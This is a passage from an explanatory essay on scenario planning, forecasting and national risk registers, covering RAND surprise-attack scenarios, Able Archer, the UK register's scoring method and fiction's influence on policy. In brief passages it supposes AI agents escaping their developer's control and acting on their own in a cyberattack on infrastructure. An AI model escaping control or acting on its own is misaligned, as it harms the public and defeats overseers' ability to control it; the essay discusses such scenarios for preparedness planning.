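People who are too sure are also the least likely to change their minds. At the port, experts who had been certain of a judgement changed it 37% of the time after working with one scenario, compared with 71% for all judgements. Part of this gap comes from the scale, since someone who is already certain can't become more certain. Even so, Collins sums up the Canadian exercise as confusing the foxes and failing to open the hedgehogs' minds.

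Tetlock still sees a use for scenarios. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes his proposal with Peter Scoblic to combine them with forecasts of "signposts", early events that would show which scenario the world was heading towards. Forecasters who have to assign a probability to such an event, and are later scored on it, have some protection against believing a scenario because it makes a good story.

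### When a prediction changes the outcome

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because of a rumour. Depositors hear that it is about to collapse and rush to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once, so the bank collapses. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. A prediction can also be self-defeating. Warnings about the year 2000 bug were self-defeating wherever they led someone to repair a program that would have failed.

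A prediction can change how likely an outcome is only if the outcome depends on people who react to the prediction. A hurricane takes the same course whether or not Louisiana has rehearsed for it, although the damage may still depend on the preparations, because a levee encourages people to build houses behind it. But a foreign government can watch an exercise, misread it, and make preparations that seem to confirm what the exercise assumed. The danger of making a scenario likelier by rehearsing it is therefore greatest when the scenario is about conflict.

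### RAND's surprise attacks

According to Montgomery and Nelson, the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher found that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States. Montgomery and Nelson call such an attack highly unlikely. Kanwisher (1989), in *Cognitive Heuristics and American Security Policy*, argued that mental shortcuts help flawed ideas about security persist long after critics have exposed them. A surprise attack is much easier to picture than a war that grows out of a misunderstanding over several weeks, especially for people who remember Pearl Harbor.

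RAND's analysts had a reason to study the hardest case, so the figure doesn't mean they thought nine nuclear wars in ten would begin this way. As Scouras notes, the United States government also used the hardest case, a massive surprise attack, to judge whether it had enough missiles, submarines and bombers.

Critics argue that this focus made another kind of war more likely. Missiles in silos are at known locations, and a Soviet missile could reach them in about half an hour. A president who wants to use them before they are destroyed has to decide within minutes, based on warnings that may be wrong. Montgomery and Nelson blame surprise-attack scenarios for hair-trigger alerts and decision-making built around speed, which increased the risk of accidental or malicious use.

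An accident on 9 November 1979 shows how a rehearsal can contribute to such a risk. Somebody at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado mistakenly fed a training scenario into the live warning system, and the screens displayed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off before staff had checked with the radar stations and satellites, which had detected no attack.

A planner who considers only surprise attacks will see the benefits of a fast launch but miss its risks. Suppose that being able to launch quickly deters the enemy and cuts the yearly chance of a surprise attack from 0.2% to 0.1%, but raises the chance of an accidental war from 0.1% to 0.3%. The combined risk rises from 0.3% to 0.4%, yet in every exercise about a surprise attack the fast launch looks like an improvement. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Deterrence may have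 been worth the risk.

The scenario didn't force anyone to choose a fast launch, either. In the 1950s Albert Wohlstetter and others at RAND studied the same surprise attack and recommended making bombers harder to destroy on the ground. Submarines are even harder to destroy because an enemy can't easily find them, so a president doesn't have to launch quickly. Planners who take a surprise attack seriously can end up with a safer force if they work out how to survive it before considering how to shoot first.

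### Able Archer

In November 1983 NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, in which headquarters staff in Western Europe practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The scenario began with a conventional war and ended with nuclear strikes. Relations with Moscow were very bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany.

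The Soviet Union was also working from a surprise-attack scenario. Since 1981 its intelligence services had been telling officers abroad, under a programme called RYaN, to report signs that the West was preparing a first strike, such as lights on late in ministries. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, said that officers sent in alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. This is much like the way if-then plans narrow attention, but across a whole bureaucracy.

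In the usual account, Soviet leaders feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack, and the world came close to nuclear war. A 1990 review by President George H. W. Bush's intelligence advisers took this account seriously. It described Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland going on higher alert, and criticised a 1984 American intelligence estimate that had concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war.

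Several historians think the estimate was closer to the truth. Simon Miles, who has worked in the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies, argues that the Soviet bloc knew Able Archer was an exercise, monitored it as it did other exercises, and did not expect an attack. He also argues that RYaN was still taking shape in 1983. Mark Kramer has found no sign of a crisis in the Politburo records. Much of the alarming version depends on Gordievsky, who knew what Moscow was telling its London office but not what the general staff believed. Important Russian military files are still closed, so the question remains open.

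Most likely, some Soviet air units raised their readiness but the leadership did not think war was about to start. If so, Able Archer is evidence that one side's rehearsal can trigger the other side's prepared response, but poor evidence that an exercise nearly caused the war it simulated. Leonard Perroots, who ran intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the Soviet activity and advised against raising the American alert level in reply. If he and the Soviet commanders had both been following a rule like "if they raise their alert, raise ours", each side's precaution would have set off the next.

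### Could scenarios of an AI race encourage one?

Some of the best-known scenarios about advanced AI, including *AI 2027*, describe the United States and China racing to build it. These scenarios are often meant as warnings, but a reader in government may still conclude that the other side is bound to race and that holding back would be foolish.

Whether this could make the prediction self-fulfilling depends on what each side wants. Suppose a country values the outcomes as follows: 10 if both sides go slowly, 7 if it races alone, 4 if both race, and 0 if only the rival races. Let p be the probability it gives to the rival going slowly. Going slowly is then the better choice if

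10p > 7p + 4(1 − p)

which works out as p > 4/7, or about 57%. A government that puts p at 65% will hold back. If a few vivid exercises lower its estimate to 50%, it will race, and the rival will have good reason to do the same. But if racing alone were worth 12 instead of 7, the country would race whatever it believed about the rival, so the scenarios would make no difference. People who disagree about the danger of race scenarios often disagree, without saying so, about which of these two situations the world is in.

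When the United States built the first atomic bomb, it was racing a rival that had largely dropped out. Many of the scientists worked on the bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. In late 1944 Allied investigators found that the German project was nowhere near a bomb. The American work went on anyway, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left the project on those grounds. Fear of a race helped to start the programme, but by then there were other reasons to continue it.

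There is very little direct evidence on AI. Companies would compete for customers, and states for military advantage, even if nobody had ever written a scenario about it, so the fact that they are competing is weak evidence that scenarios make a race likelier. There seems to be no published study that gives some officials a race scenario and others a scenario in which the two sides reach an agreement, then asks them all what they expect the rival to do and what they would do themselves. The results from Carroll's students and the transport experts suggest that both answers would shift towards whichever scenario the officials had read, but neither the students nor the experts were deciding anything about a foreign rival.

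Exercise designers can reduce the risk without waiting for the experiment. Players can practise only racing if the rival's decision to race is scripted, so designers can let the team playing the rival choose whether to race, and give both teams a way to offer a deal and check that the other side is keeping it.

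## How do governments decide which risks to prepare for?

Governments have to decide that a risk deserves an exercise before anyone can design a better exercise for it. Many start from a risk register, an official list of risks, usually ranked by likelihood and impact. Britain is a good case study because much of its method is public. The full assessment is secret, but the government publishes an edited version, and it released the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) in July. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the register has 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios, ranging from heatwaves to a nuclear miscalculation between other countries.

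### Getting onto the list

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published an official description of an earlier version of the method. A department or agency proposed a risk and supplied evidence for it. A cross-government steering group then asked whether the event would have consequences that no other entry on the list covered, or was much more likely than similar entries. Officials wanted a manageable set of risks whose consequences would represent those of the risks they left out.

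The event also had to be a credible possibility within two years, which generally meant at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. For an attack, it was enough to show that somebody had the intent and ability to carry it out, and that Britain was vulnerable.

Officials now estimate the chance of accidents and natural hazards over five years, but they still use two years for malicious risks such as cyberattacks because those threats change faster.

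It is less clear whether the likelihood floor of 1 in 100,000 still applies. The 2026 guide's account of the method doesn't mention a floor, and the lowest likelihood band is "less than 0.2%". In their paper on AI crises, Mengesha and colleagues treat the floor as current, but they pair it with a two-year horizon that no longer applies to accidents.

### One scenario for each risk

Each risk has an owner, usually the government department that deals with the subject day to day. The energy department, for example, owns the risk of a national power cut. The owner writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill. In the river flooding scenario, a large urban area floods for two weeks and loses electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

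Using a bad case for every risk stops officials from comparing the mildest version of one with the worst version of another. But the likelihood score is for a specific scenario rather than the general kind of event, so whoever writes the scenario also influences the score. For example, a flood in one town is fairly likely and does moderate damage, while a flood across three regions is much less likely and far worse. Both are valid scenarios, but they rank differently.

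Splitting a risk has a similar effect. Suppose some kind of attack has a 6% chance of happening, and the risk's owner divides it by weapon into three entries of 2% each. Each entry now falls into a lower likelihood band than the original, although the danger hasn't changed.

Governments that plan for a single scenario also overlook other forms the risk could take. Britain, for example, had planned for an influenza pandemic before it faced one caused by a coronavirus.

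### Scoring and ranking

The owner scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and panels of outside experts review the scores. The last column of the table below converts the official bands into yearly chances, assuming the risk is the same each year.

| Likelihood score | Chance over five years | Approximate chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | more than 25% | more than 1 in 18 |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 1 in 100 to 1 in 18 |
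| 3 | 1% to 5% | 1 in 500 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 500 |
| 1 | less than 0.2% | less than 1 in 2,500 |

The impact score runs from minor to catastrophic and covers seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic cost and damage to essential services. In the earlier version of the method, officials also scored "public outrage", so the formula included one political factor.

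The government then plots the risks on a grid, with the most likely and most damaging in the top right corner. A future pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. The impact score for a water infrastructure failure rose to 5 in 2026, after analysts concluded that it would disrupt other services much more than they had thought. Under the earlier method, a risk in the red part of the grid was likely to need its own plan. General plans for common consequences, such as mass casualties or a loss of power, covered most other risks.

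### How a ranking can go wrong

Many organisations multiply the likelihood and impact scores to get a single number. The British government publishes a grid instead, and the example below shows why it would be a mistake to multiply the grid's scores. The losses and impact scores are invented, and the likelihood scores follow from the British bands.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
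| Loss if it happens | £1 billion | £100 billion |
| Expected loss per year | £50 million | £100 million |
| Likelihood score | 4 | 2 |
| Impact score | 3 | 5 |
| Likelihood × impact | 12 | 10 |

Multiplying likelihood by impact ranks Risk A (4 × 3 = 12) above Risk B (2 × 5 = 10), although A's expected loss is half as large. A is 50 times as likely as B but has only twice the likelihood score, while B is 100 times as bad but has less than twice the impact score. The scores therefore understate the difference in impact more than the difference in likelihood, which puts A first. Adding the scores instead gives 7 for each risk, which is closer but still fails to show that B's expected loss is twice as large.

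The grid is least informative about rare catastrophes because its bottom likelihood band covers such a wide range of probabilities. A disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance over five years and one with a 1 in a million chance both get a likelihood score of 1. If each would cost £1 trillion, they sit in the same square even though their expected losses are £1 billion and £1 million.

A government can't decide where to spend from a ranking by expected loss alone, even a correct one. In evidence to the UK Parliament, a witness pointed out that a risk can sit in the top right-hand corner and still be easy to mitigate. Suppose £10 million a year would halve the chance of Risk A but cut the chance of Risk B by only a tenth. Spending the money on A would prevent an expected £25 million of losses, compared with £10 million for B. The faulty ranking gives the right answer here only by luck.

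### Fifteen American scenarios

In the mid-2000s, US officials wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios and used them to draw up the Target Capabilities List, which set out the capabilities the country needed. Twelve of the scenarios concerned terrorism, as Mengesha and colleagues note, and the other three were a hurricane, an earthquake and an influenza pandemic. The emphasis on terrorism skewed the list towards capabilities for dealing with attacks.

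The mix of scenarios can skew preparation toward terrorism over flooding without anyone deciding that terrorism matters more. Planners might, for example, count how many scenarios call for each capability and find that eight require decontaminating casualties and one requires rescuing people from flooded houses. If every scenario counts equally, decontamination looks eight times as important, even though American rescuers need boats every year.

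The set dates from the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which probably explains the emphasis. There was also a reasonable argument that emergency services should rehearse what they know least about, and American services had much more practice with hurricanes than with nerve gas. Many capabilities, such as running a field hospital, are also useful whatever caused the injuries. It is harder to defend how long the set stayed in use. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it kept shaping the list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.

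### Politics and the choice of risks

Recent disasters have clearly influenced the British list. Defence Online (2026) counted seven new risks in the July 2026 register. One of them, "digital resilience failure", draws on the faulty CrowdStrike software update that crashed computers around the world in July 2024. The power-cut scenario now includes lessons from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

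Roger Hargreaves, who runs the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat, described the same effect on business to the House of Lords National Resilience Committee (2026). Businesses rarely invited him to their events until cyberattacks hit Jaguar Land Rover and Marks & Spencer, but after that they invited him regularly. Hargreaves said people change their minds when they see an emergency in front of them, however much officials have warned them.

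Governments decide which risks to prepare for partly by learning from past events. A blackout in Spain is good evidence of how a blackout in Britain might spread. But a danger that has never occurred provides no such evidence, however likely it is.

The choice of risks also depends on which departments own them. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains that departments assess the likelihood and impact of their own risks. A high score gives a department more planning work but may also strengthen its claim for money, so departments could have an incentive to score risks too high or too low. Angela Eagle, the security minister, defended the system to the Lords committee, arguing that departments know their sectors and the people in them. A separate emergency agency would have to prepare for every kind of emergency without that specialist knowledge. This is a good argument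 for risks that fall within one department. The Friday night cyberattack involves several. The environment department looks after water, the health department looks after hospitals, and the science department handles AI, so each could reasonably expect one of the others to propose the scenario.

Preparation also has to compete with other spending. The Lords committee heard that 90% of Britain's penicillin comes from China, and its chair hoped the government would bring production home. Eagle promised only to monitor the risk. Hargreaves added that foreign suppliers may be cheaper and, in other circumstances, safer. Both points are fair, but a minister who funds domestic antibiotic production has to pay every year for a benefit that may not appear until a successor is in office.

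Secrecy makes it hard to tell how strong these influences are. The government leaves some highly sensitive subjects out of the public register, so an outsider who notices a gap can't know whether officials have missed a risk or hidden it. David Blagden, who has studied the British assessment, told Parliament it was a big problem that governments write lists like this for public purposes. Ministers have reasons to word a list carefully when they know that voters and foreign governments will read it.

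Fear of blame probably gives officials reasons both to record a risk and to leave it out. An official who records a risk and then does nothing leaves evidence for the next inquiry, as TEPCO's managers did with their tsunami estimate. Leaving the risk out lets the official say afterwards that nobody could have foreseen it. But adding an entry is also an easy way to avoid being accused of missing something. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* counts 38 risks on the British grid in 2020 and 63 in 2023, although a greater willingness to publish may explain the increase just as well.

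### Why rank at all?

Without a ranking of risks, a government may prepare for whichever ones its most persuasive minister worries about. With a common scale, the health department has to answer the same questions about pandemics as the energy department does about power cuts. The British assessment was originally created for this kind of comparison. The UK government's *Fact Sheet 2*, from the assessment's early years, describes it as a way to "compare, assess and prioritise" all the major risks to national security.

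People can also check a written score. Because officials had written down a number for Britain's worst case of a new non-influenza infection, Hallett's inquiry could show that it was far too small. If they had relied on a general feeling that such diseases were a minor problem, it would have been much harder to identify their mistake.

The errors are not always serious. Risk A and Risk B differ in expected loss by a factor of two, but many real risks differ by factors of hundreds, and even a crude grid will usually rank those correctly.

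All this assumes that the likelihood scores are meaningful. Shephard Media's *UK threat assessment ‘flawed’* reports that the House of Commons Defence Committee criticised an earlier version of the assessment for assuming that governments can reliably predict which threats will become real. The objection is weak for river floods but much stronger for wars and AI disasters, which have few precedents.

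### Why Britain calls AI a chronic risk

The British government divides risks into two groups. Acute risks are distinct events that need an emergency response, such as a fire or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks are long-term problems that gradually weaken the economy, security or way of life. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

In 2023 the Cabinet Office left chronic risks out of the register to keep it usable for emergency planners. The UK government covered 26 of these risks in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, in July 2025. Officials did not score them by probability and impact, as is usual, because they thought such estimates work less well for lasting, system-wide problems.

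This is partly reasonable. AI, like climate change, is not a single event, and much of its effect on security comes from worsening existing dangers such as fraud and cyberattacks. But the register also lists consequences of climate change, such as floods and heatwaves, as acute risks. The equivalent for AI would be an entry for a particular kind of AI emergency, such as agents that escape their developer's control. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) lists new entries for this year's register, but none describes such an emergency.

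In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which humans lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the register treated AI as a chronic risk, and that the science department's separate AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But keeping those scenarios in a separate register loses much of the benefit of ranking risks, which is to compare a new danger with pandemics and power cuts on the same scale.

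A risk labelled chronic has no reasonable worst-case scenario and no place on the grid. The measures listed against it are examples and may not be government policy. In a progress report on the Covid-19 Inquiry's recommendations, the UK government (2025) said that a risk will become a priority for national exercises if its assessed impact rises substantially. AI has no impact score, so it cannot become a priority in this way.

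AI still has some place in the register despite the label. Departments must now show how chronic risks, including AI, make their acute risks worse, and the 2026 guide mentions that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. The new entry for cyberattacks on water infrastructure would cover much of the Friday night attack if a criminal gang or a hostile state had sent the agents, but it would fit badly if a company had released them by accident or they were acting on their own.

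The earlier entry rules show why such an event is hard to add. The easier test for attacks required a perpetrator who intended to cause harm, and here there may be none. The other test required evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year, and Mengesha and colleagues point to forecasts that put some AI disasters well above that very low threshold. The bigger obstacle may have been a rule that let officials set a risk aside if there was not enough evidence to assess it. The rule kept speculation off the list, but it also made the least understood dangers the easiest to leave out.

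Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that the US National Preparedness Report, a federal review of the country's readiness for disasters, did not include AI risks. They also asked the government to decide what each agency would be responsible for, since an AI emergency could involve several.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Resilience Action Plan, which the UK government (2025) published alongside the analysis of chronic risks, changed how the assessment works more than how it treats AI. The Cabinet Office now shares leadership on risks that would affect the whole country at once, such as pandemics and national power cuts. This should help with emergencies that cross departmental boundaries, provided they are on the list. The government also began a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering that starts from what the country can do across many scenarios,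 an approach a later section discusses.

The July 2026 implementation report contains little new on AI. It mentions jobs, social trust, cyberattacks and deepfakes, and includes a promise to "continue to explore the challenges". This language is cautious, but in March Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the science department, told Parliament that the government was preparing for risks that included very rapid AI progress with transformative effects, according to Parallel Parliament.

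A larger change may come from the National Capabilities Assessment, an internal review of how well the government could respond to emergencies. In 2026 it covered 23 capabilities, and for the first time a dedicated team had the job of challenging its conclusions. Mengesha and colleagues call it the only current route by which Britain might prepare for an acute AI crisis. That route may be narrow, because the review measures the government against planning assumptions that come from the reasonable worst-case scenarios, and AI doesn't have one. The review will reveal a weakness in the response to runaway agents only if another scenario, perhaps a cyberattack or a power cut, exposes the same weakness.

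The Cabinet Office is also reviewing its assessment method and may use several scenarios for each risk. Changes are due from 2027. To apply this approach to AI, officials would first need to list an acute AI risk.

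## How does fiction influence which risks are taken seriously?

British officials want evidence before they add a danger to the risk register, but a film or novel can bring a danger to a president's attention without any. People who write about this usually cite three American stories, *WarGames*, *The Day After* and *The Cobra Event*. The records support the claim that they influenced presidents much better for some of these stories than for others.

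### WarGames and computer security

In *WarGames*, which opened in June 1983, a teenager looking for new video games dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David. A few days later, at a White House meeting, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. According to Kaplan's (2016) history of cyber war, Vessey came back a week later and told him the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Memos and studies followed, and 15 months after asking his question, Reagan signed a classified directive, NSDD-145.

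Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) documents the directive, in which Reagan called for "a comprehensive and coordinated approach" to protecting the government's computers and telecommunications. The evidence linking the directive to the film comes largely from Kaplan. West Point's Modern War Institute tells the same story, but its account comes from a talk Kaplan gave there, so it adds no independent evidence. MEL Magazine, however, interviewed people who had watched the film with Reagan.

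Even if Kaplan has every detail right, specialists had nothing to learn from the film. Willis Ware, an engineer at RAND, had written about the weaknesses of shared computers in 1967, and the film's writers had consulted him. In 1979, American air defence staff had also mistaken a training scenario for a Soviet attack. The film seems to have led a president to ask a question that his own experts could already answer.

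### The Day After and nuclear policy

*The Day After* is a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. About 100 million Americans watched it in November 1983, and Reagan had seen it six weeks earlier. Craig (2023) argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a "stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy".

Reagan's diary gives this only partial support. In his *Diary Entry* for 10 October 1983, he wrote that the film was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". But he concluded that America had to do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war, which he already believed. A writer for Gizmodo concludes from this and a later entry that Reagan thought the film vindicated his policy. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) says Reagan claimed in his diary that the film had helped to change his views, but the October entry contains no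 such claim.

Reagan had reasons besides *The Day After* to worry about nuclear war. Montgomery and Nelson mention a briefing on American nuclear war plans and his belief, from reading the Bible, that Armageddon would be a nuclear holocaust. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled that the Soviet reaction to the Able Archer exercise was on Reagan's mind during a trip to Asia that November, according to the National Security Archive. The new American missiles arrived in West Germany on schedule, days after the film was broadcast. Reagan spoke more gently about the Soviet Union from January 1984, and the film may have contributed, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the other influences.

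### The Cobra Event and biodefence

The third and best-documented case is Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*, published in October 1997, about a scientist who attacks New York with an engineered virus. In *Terrorists and biological weapons*, Wright (2006) describes what followed. The geneticist Craig Venter recommended the book to Bill Clinton that December. Clinton read it and asked officials for their opinions. John Hamre, a senior Pentagon official, told him the plot was "theoretically plausible". In April 1998 Clinton asked seven outside experts whether such fears were realistic. In June he asked Congress for about $300 million more for defence against biological and chemical terrorism, including $51 million for a stockpile of medicines.

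In the White House's *Interview of the President by the New York Times* (1999), Clinton named Preston's novel and said he had found Preston's sources fairly credible. He also listed the Tokyo subway attack, the Oklahoma City bombing, the Soviet weapons programme and his talks with scientists. By the end of 1997, two Pentagon panels had called for more work on these threats. The scholar Martha Crenshaw, whom TIME quotes, wrote that the April meeting took place because Clinton had read the novel. Steven Simon, who worked on counterterrorism at the White House, thought Clinton had already made up his mind by then. Both could be right, but the book was clearly one of several influences.

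Preston's novel was also less independent of the government than it looked. Richard Danzig, a defence official who had long warned about biological attack, had helped Preston gain access and offered suggestions on the writing. Frank Young, who had run the health department's emergency office, had also advised Preston. Young and Venter then helped choose the seven experts and were among them. So when Clinton asked the experts whether the novel was realistic, some of them had helped with it or recommended it.

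Others disagreed. MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) quotes C. J. Peters, an expert on dangerous viruses at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as saying of the fictional virus that there was "no way in hell it would work". It also compares perhaps 6,000 deaths a year from Ebola and similar viruses with 3 million from tuberculosis. That comparison is a little unfair, because people who prepare for epidemics worry about rare bad years rather than average ones. Paul Pillar, deputy head of the CIA's counterterrorism centre, had a better objection. He complained that exercises always used a chemical or biological attack and never a conventional one, though he did not rule out a biological attack. In August 1998 al-Qaeda killed 224 people at two American embassies in Africa with conventional explosives.

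The government made a more sensible purchase than Preston's plot called for: it bought antibiotics, which are useless against a virus like his but work against anthrax. In 2001, when someone mailed letters containing anthrax and five people died, health officials used the stockpile to supply antibiotics to people who might have been exposed.

### Do films change what the public thinks?

Campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of exploiting fears that come from films. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this claim in a survey experiment published in 2018, which they describe in Good Authority.

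Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which science fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered these questions before the ones about autonomous weapons, and the rest answered them afterwards. If being reminded of the Terminator makes people more hostile to such weapons, the group asked about science fiction first should have been more opposed. The researchers also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" made a difference.

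Neither the reminder nor the phrase had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. An earlier survey by Carpenter also found no effect from the phrase, and she concluded that people fear the weapons rather than the label. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more so if they had answered the film questions first, but this held only for the keenest fans.

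The difference between fans and everyone else is a correlation, and people who already distrust military machines may simply enjoy stories about them. The effect of the reminder on fans is better evidence because the order of the questions was random, but it comes from a small part of the sample, and such results often fail to replicate. Montgomery and Nelson cite the correlation in their warning about science fiction without mentioning that the reminder and the phrase made no difference overall.

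Reading or watching a story may affect people more than being reminded of one. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. The stories did not cause the loss of trust in politics that most people would have predicted. Later surveys on AI have mostly looked for correlations between watching science fiction and attitudes to the technology, so they can't show which causes which.

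None of this settles whether fiction affects policy, because a film that leaves average opinion unchanged can still matter a great deal if the president sees it.

### Fiction written for planners

Some authors set out to influence officials. Peter Singer and August Cole wrote *Ghost Fleet*, a novel about a future war, partly to help the United States win one. Armed forces also commission stories. The Canadian army hired the novelist Karl Schroeder to write *Crisis in Zefra* (2005), about peacekeepers in an invented African city. In 2019 the French defence ministry set up a "Red Team" of science fiction writers to imagine threats. Lawson reports that enthusiasts now call such work "fictional intelligence".

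Unlike a list of technologies, a story can show how new equipment, tired soldiers and a hostile crowd might affect one another. But whoever commissions a story usually chooses its subject. Montgomery and Nelson warn that when American agencies ask futurists to explore a specific scenario, the resulting predictions are biased towards it. A navy that commissions ten stories about war at sea learns nothing from them about whether the next war will be at sea, though it may feel that it has.

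### The zombie plan

In the summers of 2009 and 2010, instructors at US Strategic Command, which oversees American nuclear forces, taught junior officers how to write a military plan. The standard training scenarios involved Tunisia and Nigeria. The instructors worried that the public might mistake an exercise for a real plan to attack one of those countries, so they chose zombies, an enemy that nobody could take seriously.

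U.S. Strategic Command's *CONPLAN 8888* (2011), "Counter-Zombie Dominance", has the format of a real plan, with assumptions, legal considerations, and phases that run from routine monitoring to restoring civil authority. It covers eight kinds of zombie, including one that eats only plants. According to the Hoover Institution's archive record, *CONPLAN 8888 (Counter-Zombie Dominance)* (2011), the invented enemy avoided the need for classified information. When the document became public, the Defense Department told reporters that it was "not a U.S. Strategic Command plan", according to NBC Connecticut.

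The instructors say the students enjoyed the lessons and explored the basic concepts "very effectively". This is only the instructors' impression, because they did not compare these students with a class that planned for Nigeria.

The exercise could still teach something, because the students had to separate facts from assumptions and decide who would command whom, skills that apply to any enemy. They also noticed that Russia and China might mistake preparations against zombies for preparations for war, and planned to reassure them. People had worried about the same problem with Able Archer.

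The zombie scenario would be much worse for teaching officers to handle an epidemic than for teaching them to write a plan. In the plan, the law puts almost no limits on what soldiers may do to zombies. Infected people are patients with rights, and most of the difficult decisions in an epidemic follow from those rights. An impossible scenario can teach a skill if the impossible part has nothing to do with that skill. This is true of zombies when officers are learning to write a plan, but replacing patients with zombies removes the hardest part of a quarantine.

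### The case for possibilistic thinking

The sociologist Lee Clarke called some plans "fantasy documents", and he also wants planners to spend more time on worst cases. These positions are consistent because a planner can ask how bad an oil spill might be without pretending to know how to clean it up.

Clarke's argument, as Montgomery and Nelson present it, starts from the habit of treating small probabilities as zero. Before 11 September 2001, American agencies had warnings that somebody might use aircraft as weapons, but they did not act because they thought such an attack highly unlikely. Even when nobody can estimate an event's probability, planners can work out its consequences, and they may discover weaknesses that matter in other cases too.

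Clarke's example is Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States. Participants found that hospitals had no room for a surge of patients, that state and federal officials disagreed about policy, and that they needed the public's help and could not treat people only as victims. The finding about hospitals is useful even if no terrorist ever obtains smallpox, because a hospital without spare beds would struggle in any epidemic.

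Possibilistic thinking gives planners no way to divide a budget. After 2001, some American officials treated a threat with a 1% chance of being real as if it were certain, an approach that became known as the one percent doctrine. This gives the threat 100 times the weight its probability justifies, while a threat with a 0.9% chance could get none. Montgomery and Nelson call the attention to Iraq's supposed weapons a tragic example of this way of thinking.

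### Three critics of imagined futures

Montgomery and Nelson worry mainly that a few exotic scenarios crowd out a larger number of ordinary ones. They support this with the psychology of vivid stories and Kanwisher's figures on RAND's surprise-attack scenarios. Their AI example is a machine whose goal is to make paperclips and which ends up exterminating humanity. They think this joke distracts people from more likely dangers, such as an AI built to seize power.

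A 2020 paper recommends a "minimal rewrite of the future", which means changing as little as possible about technology and institutions. This protects well against nonsense but works badly when technology changes quickly. A planner who followed the advice strictly in 2020 would have excluded AI that relied on training methods not yet invented, and so could not have written a scenario about the AI agents of 2026.

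In *If and Then*, a 2007 article on the ethics of nanotechnology, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticized ethicists for starting with a conditional, such as "if we can one day connect brains to computers", and going straight on to what society must do about it. By the end of the argument, the "if" had disappeared, and readers were worrying about an imagined technology as though it were on its way. Nordmann thought ethical attention was scarce and that existing technologies deserved more of it.

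The if-then plans in psychology experiments avoid this mistake because the person does nothing until the "if" happens. Institutions find it harder to wait. A cyber agency, for example, has to pay for backups before it knows whether an attack will come. Nordmann's point is strongest against expensive preparations for a technology that may never exist, and weakest when preparation takes years and the technology might arrive sooner.

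Lawson criticises imagined scenarios of cyber catastrophe. RAND turned "the day after" into a method for exercises in the 1990s, and a study it published in 1996 described Iran launching devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson writes that in the 2026 war with Iran, cyberattacks have so far been the least effective part of Iran's response. He sees the same pattern in the exercises that AI companies have been running this year. The organisers, who may also want something from Congress, treat a catastrophe as inevitable and assume the public will panic, and journalists then report the scenario as evidence of the threat.

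An exercise is not evidence that its scenario will happen. But years without a rare disaster are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If the yearly chance of a cyber catastrophe had been 3%, the chance of seeing none in thirty years would have been about 40%, compared with about 4% if the yearly chance had been 10%. The lack of a catastrophe since 1996 is therefore strong evidence against the view that one was imminent then, but much weaker evidence against a yearly chance of 3%. The attacks in that period were also carried out by human hackers, so the record may be a poorer guide to attacks by AI.

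Lawson's list of official fictions includes Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team broke into Pentagon networks with publicly available tools. Much of the surrounding crisis was invented, but the break-ins were real and gave defenders evidence that their networks were vulnerable, which a novel could not have done. Lawson accepts that planning matters and that some exercises are more than "ghost stories".

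### "That's science fiction"

Montgomery and Nelson describe two bad arguments about autonomous weapons, both of which treat a film as evidence. One side asks "What about the Matrix?", and the other replies that this is science fiction, so nobody needs to think about it.

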